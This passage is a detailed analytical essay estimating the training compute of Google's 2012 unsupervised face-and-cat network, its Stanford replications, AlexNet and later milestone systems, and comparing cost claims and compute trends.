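The group's closest test of this varied the width of the patches from 12 to 20 pixels and the number of maps from 6 to 10. Le and colleagues report that accuracy on faces was "only slightly sensitive" to either. By the same arithmetic as before, 6 maps give a network of about 0.7 billion weights, 10 maps give 1.7 billion, and a patch width of 12 pixels gives 0.6 billion, about half the size of the original. The network could therefore have been half as large with little loss of accuracy on faces. This counts somewhat against the conjecture, but it doesn't show how a network with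 10 million weights would have performed.

Some observers at the time drew a much stronger conclusion. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post by a Google employee from the week of the conference, credits the advance to "just" throwing more computation at the problem and calls raw computation the key limiting factor for machine learning. His reason was that the leading methods had gained little from faster machines for twenty years, while this one could use 16,000 cores. He also expected much more algorithmic progress. But the post doesn't mention the controls, and its claim that performance had risen in step with scale goes beyond the experiments, which did not compare the network with a small version of itself.

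### How many operations the training took

Three days on 16,000 cores come to 1.15 million core-hours. The number of operations is much less certain.

By the rule of 6 FLOP per weight, which applies here because the network doesn't share weights, one pass over the data takes

6 × 10^9 weights × 10^7 images = 6 × 10^16 FLOP

if one rounds the network to a billion weights. This is probably too low. The 1.15 billion weights seem to be those of the filters alone, and the decoder has as many again. Including the decoder roughly doubles the count, to about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP per pass. The cost of pooling and normalisation is small by comparison.

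Le and colleagues do not report how many passes the network made, so the total remains unknown. The hardware sets an upper limit. Google did not name the processors, but a typical server core of about 2010 ran at roughly 2.5 billion cycles per second and could complete four operations per cycle on double-precision (64-bit) numbers. This gives a peak of 10^10 FLOP/s, and the limit for the whole run is

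16,000 cores × 10^10 FLOP/s × 259,200 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

The peak speed is an assumption. With single-precision (32-bit) numbers the same core could do twice as much, and Le lists the choice between single and double precision among the things the group worked on to scale up training. The utilisation implied by different numbers of passes is:

| Passes over the data | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of peak |
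|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 to 1.4 × 10^17 | 0.15 to 0.3% |
| 10 | 0.6 to 1.4 × 10^18 | 1.5 to 3% |
| 50 | 3 to 7 × 10^18 | 7 to 17% |

OpenAI usually assumes 17 per cent utilisation for ordinary processors, which would mean at least 50 passes and a total of 7 × 10^18 FLOP. Benchmarks by Dean and colleagues make that rate unlikely. Their 1.7-billion-weight network ran 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one, so each machine did about 15 per cent of the work it could have done alone. If the Google network lost as much efficiency, and 845 of the 1,000 machines ran copies of it, utilisation could not have exceeded 12.5 per cent even with every core at its peak. If a single machine managed a third of its peak, utilisation across the cluster would be about 4 per cent, giving 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP. This is only a rough guide, because the benchmark network had a different layout and ran on fewer machines.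 A reasonable range for the training compute is 6 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

Exchanging weights can keep a cluster this far below its peak speed. Each of the 169 machines in a copy of the model held about 6.8 million filter weights, or 27 megabytes. At full speed, such a machine would take 0.025 seconds to do the arithmetic for a batch of 100 images. Over a network link of one gigabit per second, common in data centres at the time, it would take about 0.2 seconds to fetch the weights and as long again to send back the gradient. If the machines had exchanged weights at every batch, they would have spent most of each step waiting, even if they calculated and communicated at the same time. The group could reduce the wait by exchanging weights less often.

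AlexNet, later in 2012, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP on two graphics cards. The Google network would have needed between four and eight passes over its images to match that, so the run on 16,000 cores may well have performed less arithmetic than the run on two cards, though it may also have performed several times more. Sevilla and colleagues do not cite the Google network, but the trend they fit to record-setting runs goes from 6 × 10^16 FLOP in 2009 to 3 × 10^18 in 2016, and the range for the Google network falls almost exactly between those values. One pass over the speech network's 1.1 billion examples takes 2.8 × 10^17 FLOP, at least twice as much as a pass by the billion-weight image network.

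Even the core-hours are somewhat uncertain. The paper gives 1,000 machines and three days. The slides for the conference talk by Le and colleagues give 1,000 machines and one week, and those for *Tera-scale deep learning* give 2,000 machines and one week. All three list 16,000 cores, so the number of machines doesn't affect the total, but a week would raise it to 2.7 million core-hours and the hardware limit to nearly 10^20 FLOP. The slides may describe a different or longer run. The number of passes is unknown in either case, so a longer run would not necessarily mean more arithmetic.

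A single graphics card of the type used to train AlexNet, running at a third of its peak speed, would perform 6 × 10^16 FLOP in about 32 hours. But the card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, and the network's filter weights alone took up 4.6 gigabytes.

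## The same kind of result with 30 machines, then with three

Researchers at Stanford University soon trained face detectors on unlabelled YouTube images with far fewer machines. Their first system used a form of clustering instead of Google's neural network and ran on 30 machines. Their second kept Google's design but ran on graphics cards in three servers. Adam Coates was the first author of the papers on both systems, and Andrew Ng co-authored those papers and Google's.

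### Clustering 57 million patches

In *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2012), Coates, Karpathy and Ng took thumbnails from 1.4 million YouTube videos, shrank them to 128 by 96 pixels, converted them to grey and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random. Most patches showed clutter or part of an object, and well under 0.1 per cent contained a well-framed face. Google had used whole frames, where the person filming may have put the face in a convenient place. Using random patches rules out this framing as the reason a face feature emerges.

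The K-means system alternates between two steps. The first learns filters with a variant of K-means that approximates every patch x by a single filter multiplied by a number:

minimise Σᵢ ‖D cᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The columns of D are the filters, each of length 1, and cᵢ may contain only one non-zero value. For fixed filters, the best filter d for a patch x is the one for which d · x is largest in absolute value. The algorithm assigns each patch to its best filter, adjusts the filters to fit their patches, and repeats.

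The second step groups similar filters. The distance between two filters is

d(k, l) = √(2 − 2 dₖ · dₗ)

which is 0 for identical filters and about 1.4 for unrelated ones. A group starts with one randomly chosen filter. Any filter within a fixed distance of any member joins, until no candidates remain or the two most distant members are 1.5 apart. Because a new filter needs to resemble only one member, a group can form a chain, for instance of edges that each lie slightly further to the right. The group's output is the largest response among its filters, so it reacts to an edge at any of those positions.

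Google's pooling units had a similar purpose, but the grid fixed in advance which filters each unit combined. Here the learned filters determine the grouping, which takes very little computation.

The first layer has 6,400 filters, each 8 by 8 pixels, arranged in 128 groups. A 32-by-32 patch contains 16 blocks of that size, so the first layer turns it into 16 × 128 = 2,048 numbers. The system then runs K-means again on these numbers to learn 150,000 second-layer filters, and groups those too. The run took three days on 30 machines with 240 cores in total, and almost all of that time went into the second-layer filters.

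To find a face feature, Coates and colleagues used tens of thousands of labelled face images, some of them shifted and resized copies, and several hundred thousand images without faces. Their measure was the area under the precision-recall curve:

| Detector | Area |
|---|---|
| Best filter learned directly from 32-by-32 patches | 64% |
| Linear classifier trained with labels | 77% |
| Best group of second-layer filters | 80% |
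| Best second-layer filter | 86% |

The best feature learned without labels therefore beat a classifier trained on half of the labelled images. But that classifier was a weak baseline, because it applied one set of weights to the raw pixels, and no single set fits faces of many sizes in many positions. A good supervised face detector would have been a much harder test.

The 64 per cent in the first row came from filters trained on a smaller collection with more faces. On the full set of patches, the same one-layer method learned only edges and arcs and scored about 45 per cent. Google's K-means control, which apparently clustered whole images, had also done poorly. K-means worked much better when it learned small filters first, grouped them and then clustered the results.

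Coates and colleagues overstated their case when they concluded that almost any implementation of existing feature-learning ideas would find such features if run at a large enough scale. Google's deep autoencoders used 1,000 machines, yet on faces they scored below the best patch copied from the training images. The K-means system also found a detector only for faces, the most common object in its data, and Coates and colleagues left other kinds of object to larger systems. They argued that a system with too few features would ignore rare objects, but they reported no run with fewer second-layer filters, so the number a face detector needs remains unknown.

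### Why 86 per cent is not better than 81.7

The 86 per cent is not comparable with the Google network's 81.7 per cent on faces, because the two figures measure different things. Google reported accuracy, the share of all test images classified correctly. The K-means figure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged images that really show faces, and recall is the share of all faces that the detector flags. Lowering the detector's threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision.

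The two measures also react differently to the mix of images. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of faces and 10 per cent of other images:

| Share of faces in the test set | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 35.2% (Google's test set) | 86% | 81% |
| 10% | 89% | 47% |

When faces are rarer, the same detector's accuracy rises and its precision drops sharply. The baselines also differ. Always answering "no" was right 64.8 per cent of the time on Google's test, while ranking images at random gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of faces, perhaps 10 per cent on the K-means test. Converting one score into the other requires the detector's outputs for the individual images.

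### Google's design on twelve graphics cards

The second Stanford project allows a closer comparison with Google's network. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a network with the same nine layers, and with separate weights at every position. ("COTS HPC" stands for commodity off-the-shelf high-performance computing.) It had about 1.8 billion weights and learned from 10 million YouTube thumbnails of 200 by 200 pixels. Training took "a couple of days" on three servers, each with four Nvidia GTX 680 graphics cards.

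Each card had 4 gigabytes of memory and could perform about 10^12 FLOP/s in single precision. The weights alone took up 7.2 gigabytes, too much for one card, but they fit easily in the twelve cards' combined 48 gigabytes. The remaining obstacles were that the calculations were poorly suited to graphics cards and that the cards had to exchange results very quickly.

The first obstacle is that connections are local, so each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. A layer can be written as a matrix multiplication Y = WX, where each row of W holds one unit's weights and each column of X holds one image, but nearly all of W is then zero. Ordinary multiplication code would spend most of its time multiplying by those zeros, and general code for matrices with many zeros is slow. The team's first attempt reached 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, less than a third of what the card could do.

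They solved this with a small change to the network. They arranged the units in blocks of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128, made all the units in a block look at the same patch of 20 by 20 pixels, and moved the patch by four pixels from one block to the next. The non-zero weights of a block then form a small matrix without gaps:

Y_F = W_F X_F

A graphics card calculates much faster than it can read its memory, so it needs to use each number many times. In the first layer, W_F has 128 rows and 20 × 20 × 3 = 1,200 columns, and X_F holds the same 1,200 pixel values for each of the 96 images in a batch. Multiplying them takes about 29 million operations on 269,000 input numbers, or about 110 operations per number. If only 8 units shared a patch, as in Google's network, there would be about 15 operations per number.

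With the new layout, the three main multiplications ran at 7.0 to 8.9 × 10^11 FLOP/s, compared with 1.08 × 10^12 for an ordinary matrix multiplication on the same card.

The second obstacle was communication. If every card kept a full copy of the weights and trained on different images, the cards would have to exchange all their weights or gradients. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying 250 million weights, or 1 gigabyte, takes at least 8 seconds over ordinary Ethernet, while a card computes the gradient for one image in milliseconds.

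They divided the image among the cards instead, much as Google divided it among the 169 machines running each copy of its network. Each card keeps the weights for its own region and needs only the values of units just across the border from the other cards. All the cards work on the same batch, so the weights never go out of date, as they could with Google's five separate copies. But the cards must wait for one another at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, so even small delays add up.

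The servers therefore used InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, with a top speed of 56 gigabits per second. For a batch of 96 images, a border strip 16 values wide and 184 long, with 8 maps, amounts to about 9 megabytes. Sending it takes 72 milliseconds at one gigabit per second and 1.3 milliseconds over InfiniBand. At full speed, the twelve cards could do the arithmetic for a stage of 600 million weights in about 30 to 60 milliseconds, so on the slower network they would have spent much of their time waiting for data.

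Extra cards helped only when the network was large. Splitting a small network across more cards soon left each one with too little work to make up for the time spent communicating.

### Better on faces, slightly worse on cats

The team tested every unit in the trained network, as Google had, and reported the best one for each kind of object:

| | Faces | Bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |
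| Three-server replication, 1.8 billion weights | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| Larger network on 16 servers, 11.2 billion weights | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |
| Best unit in the untrained Stanford network | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

Stanford's three-server replication was 6.5 points better on faces, 3.5 points better on bodies and 1.8 points worse on cats. These differences are too uncertain to show that either network was better overall. Google trained on random video frames, while Stanford used thumbnails, which represent the whole video and may show faces more often or more clearly. Stanford's network also had more than 1.5 times as many weights as Google's.

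The face tests came from the same two public collections but contained different images. The Stanford set had 13,152 faces and 48,000 other images, and the team weighted the results to match Google's proportions. A footnote in their paper describes Google's set as 13,026 faces and 37,000 other images, but 37,000 was the total number of images. The mistake was probably only in the description, because with 37,000 other images, always answering "no" would have been right 74.0 per cent of the time. The paper gives 64.7 per cent, which fits the correct proportions.

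Google trained all three stages together and gave the decoder its own weights, while the Stanford team trained one stage at a time and used the filter weights in reverse as the decoder. The Stanford team also tried adjusting all the stages together, which reduced the error that training minimises but did not improve the detectors.

Despite these differences, the network in the replication learned detectors for the same three kinds of object, with about the same accuracy. It had nearly the same design and was also trained without labels on the same kind of data.

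### Six times as many weights, lower scores

The team then used all 16 of its servers, with 64 graphics cards in total, to train a network of 11.2 billion weights on the same images. Most of the added weights came from enlarging the filters in the second and third stages from 20 by 20 positions and 8 maps to 32 by 32 positions and 18 maps. One pass through the data took about 17 hours for an upper stage. Training took roughly three days, because the two upper stages had two passes each and the first stage was quick.

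The larger network scored lower on all three tests, by 1.7 points on faces, 5.7 on bodies and 3.6 on cats. Coates and colleagues called this surprising. Adding nonlinear functions and tuning the settings extensively raised the scores only slightly. They concluded that they had not yet found an algorithm and architecture that made good use of the extra size, and that networks this large might need new algorithms or new methods of analysis.

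The run occupied 4,608 GPU-hours, eight times as many as the three-server replication would have used in two days, and produced poorer detectors. This is direct evidence that more computation was not enough to improve this method. One such network can't show that larger networks are worse in general, though. The team had kept the 5-by-5 pooling blocks, although larger filters may need different ones, and had not increased the number of images along with the number of weights.

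NVIDIA left this out of its press release from the week of the conference, *Researchers Deploy GPUs to Build World's Largest Artificial Neural Network* (2013), and claimed that a bigger network is likely to be more accurate. One of the paper's authors worked at NVIDIA. The company also gave the size of the network that learned to recognise cats as 1.7 billion weights, which is the size of the ImageNet network that Dean and colleagues trained. The "6.5 times bigger" in the announcement compares the Stanford network with that ImageNet network. The cat network had about 1.15 billion filter weights, so the Stanford network was nearly ten times larger than the cat network.

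### Where the saving came from

The figures for the replication assume that "a couple of days" means two. As before, each ordinary processor core counts as 10^10 FLOP/s.

| | Google network | K-means system | Three-server replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1,000 | 30 | 3 |
| Processors | 16,000 cores | 240 cores | 12 graphics cards |
| Time | 3 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| Processor time | 1.15 million core-hours | 17,280 core-hours | 576 GPU-hours |
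| Hardware limit (FLOP) | 4 × 10^19 | 6 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^18 |
| One pass over the data (FLOP) | 0.6 to 1.4 × 10^17 | 0.35 × 10^17 | 1.1 to 2.2 × 10^17 |

For the replication, the rule of 6 FLOP per weight gives

6 × 1.8 × 10^9 weights × 10^7 images ≈ 1.1 × 10^17 FLOP

per pass. The higher figure includes the decoder. Using the same weights for both jobs saves memory, but the cards still have to do both sets of multiplications.

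The Stanford replication used 333 times fewer machines and a shorter run, so it took 6 machine-days instead of 3,000, a reduction of 500 times. At peak speed, a server with four graphics cards was 25 times faster than one of Google's 16-core machines, which leaves a factor of 20 to explain. The Stanford network also had more weights, so each pass over the data took about 1.6 times as much arithmetic as in Google's. If both networks made the same number of passes, the Stanford hardware must have run at about 30 times Google's utilisation.

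The timings for the 11.2-billion-weight network provide a check on this. Two passes at 6 to 12 FLOP per weight take 1.3 to 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP. The 64 cards could have done 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP in three days, so utilisation was about 8 to 16 per cent. If the smaller network also made two passes in two days, its utilisation was 10 to 21 per cent and its training compute was 2 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Two passes of Google's network would have used 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of its cluster's capacity.

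Neither team reported the number of passes for these two networks, so part of the factor of 20 may come from a shorter training run. Google's five copies often worked with out-of-date weights, which may have required extra passes. If Google made 20 passes and Stanford made 2, the shorter run would explain a factor of about six after allowing for the larger network, and better utilisation would explain the remaining factor of about three. But the network, the objective and the amount of data were nearly the same in both projects, and nothing in the Stanford procedure reduced the computation needed for each pass. Most of the saving came from faster processors and from using them more fully.

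Training the replication took an estimated 2 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP. This is within the estimated range for the Google network, 6 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so the estimates do not show that the replication used less compute. Even if every card had run at full speed for two days, the replication could not have used more than 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

The K-means system is a different case, because it ran on ordinary cores and changed the learning method. For each patch, it compares 2,048 numbers with 150,000 filters:

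2 × 2,048 × 150,000 × 57 million patches ≈ 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP per pass

This is between a quarter and three fifths of a pass of the Google network. Clustering needs only about 2 FLOP per weight because, after finding the best filter for a patch, the algorithm adjusts only that filter, whereas gradient descent must calculate a slope for every weight. Coates and colleagues expected other methods for learning such features to take unreasonably long on their cluster.

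Core-hours fell by a factor of 67, much more than the arithmetic did. The 240 cores could have made at most 18 passes in three days, so the total was between 3.5 × 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which again overlaps with Google's range. If the two systems made equally many passes, the new method reduced the arithmetic by a factor of 2 to 4, and better utilisation accounted for the rest of the fall in core-hours. The new method also solved a smaller problem. Its grey patches had less than a hundredth as many values as Google's colour images, and it produced only a face detector.

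### One million dollars and 20,000 dollars

The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear*, citing *Wired*, reported that Google's equipment cost around $1 million and the Stanford system around $20,000. It then stated that the researchers had used "this cheap rig" to train the network with 11 billion weights. That network needed 64 graphics cards across 16 servers. A price of $20,000 would leave about $310 per card, even if the servers, processors and InfiniBand equipment had cost nothing.

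The figure makes sense only for the three-server system, at about $6,700 per server. In the presentation *Accelerating Understanding*, Oberlin (2014) gave costs of $33,000 for three servers with twelve graphics cards and $5 million for Google's 1,000 machines. At that price per server, $11,000, 16 servers would cost $176,000. Oberlin was a chief technology officer at NVIDIA, which sells graphics cards, so he had a reason to make the contrast look large.

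| | Google's machines | Three servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Register | $1 million | $20,000 | 50 |
| Oberlin | $5 million | $33,000 | 150 |
| Oberlin, power | 600 kW | 4 kW | 150 |

Neither estimate for Google comes from the company, and the two differ mostly in the price of a server. One million dollars works out to $1,000 for each 16-core machine, which seems low for the time, while $5 million works out to $5,000.

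These prices are also for buying the hardware, which a training run uses for only a few days. If the machines last three years, three days on Google's cluster would cost between $2,700 and $13,700, and two days on the Stanford servers between about $40 and $60, excluding electricity. By Oberlin's power figures, Google's run used 43,200 kilowatt-hours and the Stanford run used 192. The purchase price still mattered a great deal to a university laboratory that had no large cluster to borrow.

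Oberlin's slide also lists 18,432 cores for the three servers. That count is not comparable to the 16,000 cores in Google's cluster, because the "cores" of a graphics card are simple arithmetic units that work in step.

### Help from the first experiment

The replication drew on the people and findings of the Google project, so it was not an independent rediscovery. Ng worked on all three papers. Coates and colleagues thanked Quoc Le, the first author of the Google paper, for help in reproducing its results, and Le and colleagues had earlier thanked Coates for suggestions. Coates and colleagues already had a layout for the network, an objective and a value for the sparsity penalty, and they knew that the combination could learn to detect faces.

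The 576 GPU-hours are therefore the compute used to repeat a known experiment. They leave out the runs Google made while developing the design and the runs the Stanford team made while writing and testing its code. No published figure exists for either. The replication can't show whether researchers with three servers would have found the design themselves.

The Stanford result shows that Google's final run did not require a thousand machines. The Stanford code ran slightly faster on an overclocked GTX 580, released in 2010, than on the GTX 680. So fast enough cards were available before Google's experiment, but the code to make twelve of them work together on such a network was not.

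## AlexNet and the advances that followed, 2012 to 2019

In September 2012, a few months after Google presented its face detector, AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition by more than 10 percentage points. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. It learned from labelled photographs, and its success turned most image recognition research towards training with labels.

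### How AlexNet worked

ImageNet holds over 15 million photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Its creators collected them from the web and paid people to label them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The competition used 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Each entry could name five categories per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The Toronto entry's top-5 error was 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent.

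AlexNet has five convolutional layers, followed by three in which every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. The first layer moves 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, across the image in steps of four pixels. The convolutional layers contain about 2.3 million of the network's 61 million weights but do more than 90% of the arithmetic. The rule of 6 FLOP per weight would therefore understate AlexNet's training compute by a factor of about twelve.

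The units use the function max(0, z) and are therefore called rectified units. Earlier networks mostly used S-shaped functions, which flatten out when the sum z is large. The slope there is close to zero, so the weights hardly change and training is slow. In a test on CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network reached a training error of 25 per cent six times faster with rectified units than with an S-shaped function.

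Dropout, in contrast, roughly doubled the number of training steps. For each training image, it randomly switches off about half of the units in two of the fully connected layers. No unit can then rely on a particular combination of others, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the training images. Without dropout, AlexNet did much worse on new images than on its training images.

Each graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so the Toronto group put half of the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. The group also trained a version on one card, with half as many filters in most of the convolutional layers, and its top-5 error was 1.2 points higher. The second card therefore accounts for only a small part of the lead over the runner-up.

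AlexNet's winning error rate of 15.3 per cent came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million ImageNet photographs. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 per cent on a separate set of images, which would still have won by about eight percentage points. The usual compute estimate for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, covers one network. The five networks that didn't use the larger collection would together have taken about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. The other two would have added an unknown amount.

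### Two cards against 16,000 cores

Training one network took between five and six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. OpenAI estimates that this training used 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP. That is within the range for the Google network, 6 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP, so the two systems probably took a similar amount of computation to train. Epoch AI lists 6.0 × 10^17 FLOP for the Google network, which would correspond to ten passes over its images.

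AlexNet used 264 GPU-hours on two cards, and the Google network used 1.15 million core-hours on a cluster. The two cards' combined peak speed was about a fiftieth of the cluster's, but they ran for nearly twice as long and at about 30 per cent of their peak. A plausible guess for the cluster is a few per cent of its peak.

The networks also solved different problems. Google's learned to find faces without labels, while AlexNet learned from hand-labelled photographs to sort images into predefined categories. These two results, among the best known of 2012, needed similar amounts of arithmetic, but that doesn't show which method used it better.

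### The convolutional networks of 2011

AlexNet's main ingredients were already in use. In 2011, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, by Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, described convolutional networks trained on labelled images using a desktop machine with four graphics cards, two of them GTX 580s. It reported error rates of 0.35 per cent on handwritten digits, 2.53 per cent on the toy photographs of NORB and 19.51 per cent on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error rate was slightly lower than the 20.4 per cent that K-means had reached with 4,000 features.

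Most of their success on CIFAR-10 came from altering the training images. Without this, the error never fell below 28 per cent. Shifting the images slightly at random brought it down to almost 20 per cent, and a larger network accounted for the remaining improvement. Widening the layers from 100 to 300 maps lowered the error, but widening them to 400 raised it again.

Epoch AI estimates that training the NORB network took 2.6 × 10^16 FLOP, an eighteenth of AlexNet's total. This estimate may be too high, because Cireşan and colleagues needed about five passes of 35 minutes each, or just under three hours, and a GTX 580 running at full speed for three hours performs only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP.

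They also found that their program ran two to three times faster on a GTX 480, a card from 2010, than on a GTX 285 from early 2009. If newer cards sped up AlexNet's code by as much, two GTX 285s would have needed between 11 and 17 days for the same training, leaving aside their smaller memory. A university laboratory could therefore have afforded AlexNet's compute around 2009, the year ImageNet first appeared.

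Few researchers used graphics cards for machine learning before 2012, according to OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues consider the practice already common for large models by 2010 and trace it to a 2005 paper. Their examples show that it was possible, but there are only a handful, which is compatible with OpenAI's account of what most researchers did.

### A faster trend without a visible break

If AlexNet's success depended on a sudden jump in compute, the jump should appear in the record of training runs. Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable discontinuity, although the doubling time for training compute fell from 21 months to about six around 2010. The later doubling time is almost the same whether the new era starts in 2010 or 2012. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010, partly because large networks on graphics cards were already beating older methods at recognizing digits and traffic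 signs, and speech researchers were turning to deep learning before the 2012 competition.

AlexNet was still a large run for its time. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend line to all models since 2010, and its value for September 2012 is about 6 × 10^16 FLOP, an eighth of AlexNet's compute. But several other systems that year used about as much as AlexNet. Epoch AI gives 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP for a network that traced cell boundaries in electron microscope images, 3.1 × 10^17 for Google's speech network and 2.7 × 10^17 for the Toronto group's earlier ImageNet network with dropout.

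AlexNet used far more compute than neural networks had a few years earlier, but not an exceptional amount for 2012. Most of the increase came from a general move to graphics cards. AlexNet's designers expected that faster cards and bigger data sets alone would improve their results. Later networks reached AlexNet's accuracy with much less compute, so the task did not require 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, although nobody in 2012 knew how to do it with less.

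OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months for 2012 to 2018 suggests a much steeper rise. Sevilla and colleagues get 3.7 months from their own data for nearly the same period when they treat all models as one trend. They prefer to separate a group of very large training runs that began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Each of these runs used about a hundred times more compute than an ordinary milestone model, probably because large companies were willing to pay for them. Without them, the doubling time for the same period is 4.5 months.

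OpenAI's figure also depends heavily on its estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo. OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, or about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI lists 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of that. With the lower figure, training compute grew by a factor of 1,400 from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero in just over five years, doubling every 5.8 months.

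Training compute has kept growing at close to that pace. Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3 in May 2020 and 5.0 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, the largest run in its table. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 1,600 in 61 months, doubling every 5.8 months, or growing about 4.2 times a year. An estimate from two record runs is crude, but it agrees with the longer series.

These trends describe typical or large runs, so they are a poor guide to how little compute a new ability can take. Before fitting their trend lines, Sevilla and colleagues removed systems that used unusually little compute. They removed only five of the 123 systems, but these often came from fairly new areas, such as poker and the card game Hanabi, where a first demonstration is most likely.

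### How much compute later first demonstrations took

The table below lists well-known results from 2012 to 2020, along with one successor that used less compute. The cases are not a random sample, because each is famous and has a published source that gives its compute or enough detail to estimate it. Several also come from lists that OpenAI drew up with compute in mind. Architecture search and AlphaGo Zero appeared in an analysis of systems that had used a great deal of compute, and word2vec and the Transformer appeared in an appendix of results that had used little. Counting rows therefore can't show what share of advances needed large amounts of compute. The table also omits forgotten failures, including low-compute ideas that never worked and large runs that taught researchers nothing.

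The compute figures are Epoch AI's except where the text gives another source. The ranks come from sorting the systems in its table by compute within each year. Many systems have no compute estimate. In 2013, for instance, only 10 of 19 have one.

| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Rank in its year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2 graphics cards, 5 to 6 days | 3rd of 8 |
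| DistBelief language model | 2013 | 2.6 × 10^18 | 180 cores, 14 days | 1st of 10 |
| word2vec | 2013 | 3.9 × 10^16 | 125 to 140 cores, 2 to 2.5 days | 6th of 10 |
| DQN (Atari games) | 2013 | 2.8 × 10^15 | not listed | 9th of 10 |
| Neural Architecture Search | 2016 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 800 graphics cards, 28 days | 2nd of 15 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 8 graphics cards | 10th of 20 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 (OpenAI: 1.5 × 10^23) | not listed | 2nd of 20 (OpenAI: 1st) |
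| Single-card architecture search | 2018 | at most 6 × 10^17 | 1 graphics card, under 16 hours | not listed |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10,000 graphics cards | 1st of 32 |

#### Cheap from the start

DQN is the clearest case of a new ability that took little arithmetic. The network receives recent screen images from an Atari game and estimates, for each possible action, the total score the player will go on to earn. After every action, the program knows a little more and moves its estimate towards

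points just gained + γ × best estimate for the next screen

where γ is slightly below 1, so that points count for less the later they come. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) reports better results than any earlier method in six of seven games, with the same network design and settings for all of them. Its training took less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute. One GTX 580 at a third of its peak speed could do that arithmetic in an hour and a half, although running the games takes extra time.

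The Transformer, a network design that Google introduced for translation, ranked in the middle of its year's systems by training compute. It lets every word in a sentence draw directly on every other word, so a graphics card can process all the words at once during training. Epoch AI estimates that Google's previous translation system, from 2016, used 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, about 900 times the Transformer's compute. Most of that gap arises because the version Google put into service learned from far more text, which accounts for a factor of about 32 in OpenAI's very similar estimate. Without that factor, OpenAI's estimate is 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, or 28 times the Transformer's compute. The Transformer also scored higher on the standard English–German test, and its advantage over older designs later turned out to grow with scale.

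#### Word vectors without the hidden layer

Word2vec turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "big" from the one for "biggest" and adding the one for "small" often gives a vector whose nearest word, leaving out those three, is "smallest". Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) wrote nearly 20,000 questions of this type for *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* to compare methods.

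Before that, researchers often got word vectors from a neural language model, which learns them while predicting each word from the N words before it. The number of weights involved in one prediction is

N × D + N × D × H + H × log₂V

where D is the length of a word vector, H the number of units in the hidden layer and V the size of the vocabulary. The logarithm appears because the program arranges the vocabulary as a tree and only has to choose a branch at each level. With N = 10, D = 100, H = 500 and a million words, the total is about 511,000, of which the middle term makes up 500,000.

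The simpler of the two word2vec models removes the hidden layer. It averages the vectors of the words before and after a gap and predicts the missing word directly, which involves only

N × D + D × log₂V

weights, or 3,000 in the same example. Even with vectors ten times as long, the number is 30,000, a seventeenth of the language model's.

Google had trained an older kind of language model on DistBelief, the software behind its face detector. After 14 days on 180 cores, the model answered 50.8 per cent of the questions correctly. The simpler word2vec model got 63.7 per cent after two days on 140 cores, a ninth of the core-hours. The other word2vec model, which predicts the surrounding words from the middle word, got 65.6 per cent after two and a half days on 125 cores. Both word2vec models had much longer vectors than the language model, and longer vectors help accuracy. But when Mikolov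 and colleagues separately compared the models using the same data and vector length, neither word2vec model did worse than the language model on questions of meaning or of grammar.

Epoch AI's compute totals for the two models differ by a factor of 67, much more than the core-hours do. Its figure of 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP for the language model is probably too high. It would require every core to sustain 1.2 × 10^10 operations per second for two weeks, which is more than the peak assumed above for an ordinary core. By the formula, a model with the dimensions in the example would need about 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP for one pass through the 6 billion words of training text, so even fifty passes would take less than 10^18. Epoch AI's figure for word2vec equals an upper limit that OpenAI had published. Word2vec probably reduced the compute per pass by a factor nearer 17 than 67. The language model may not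 have been the largest training run of 2013.

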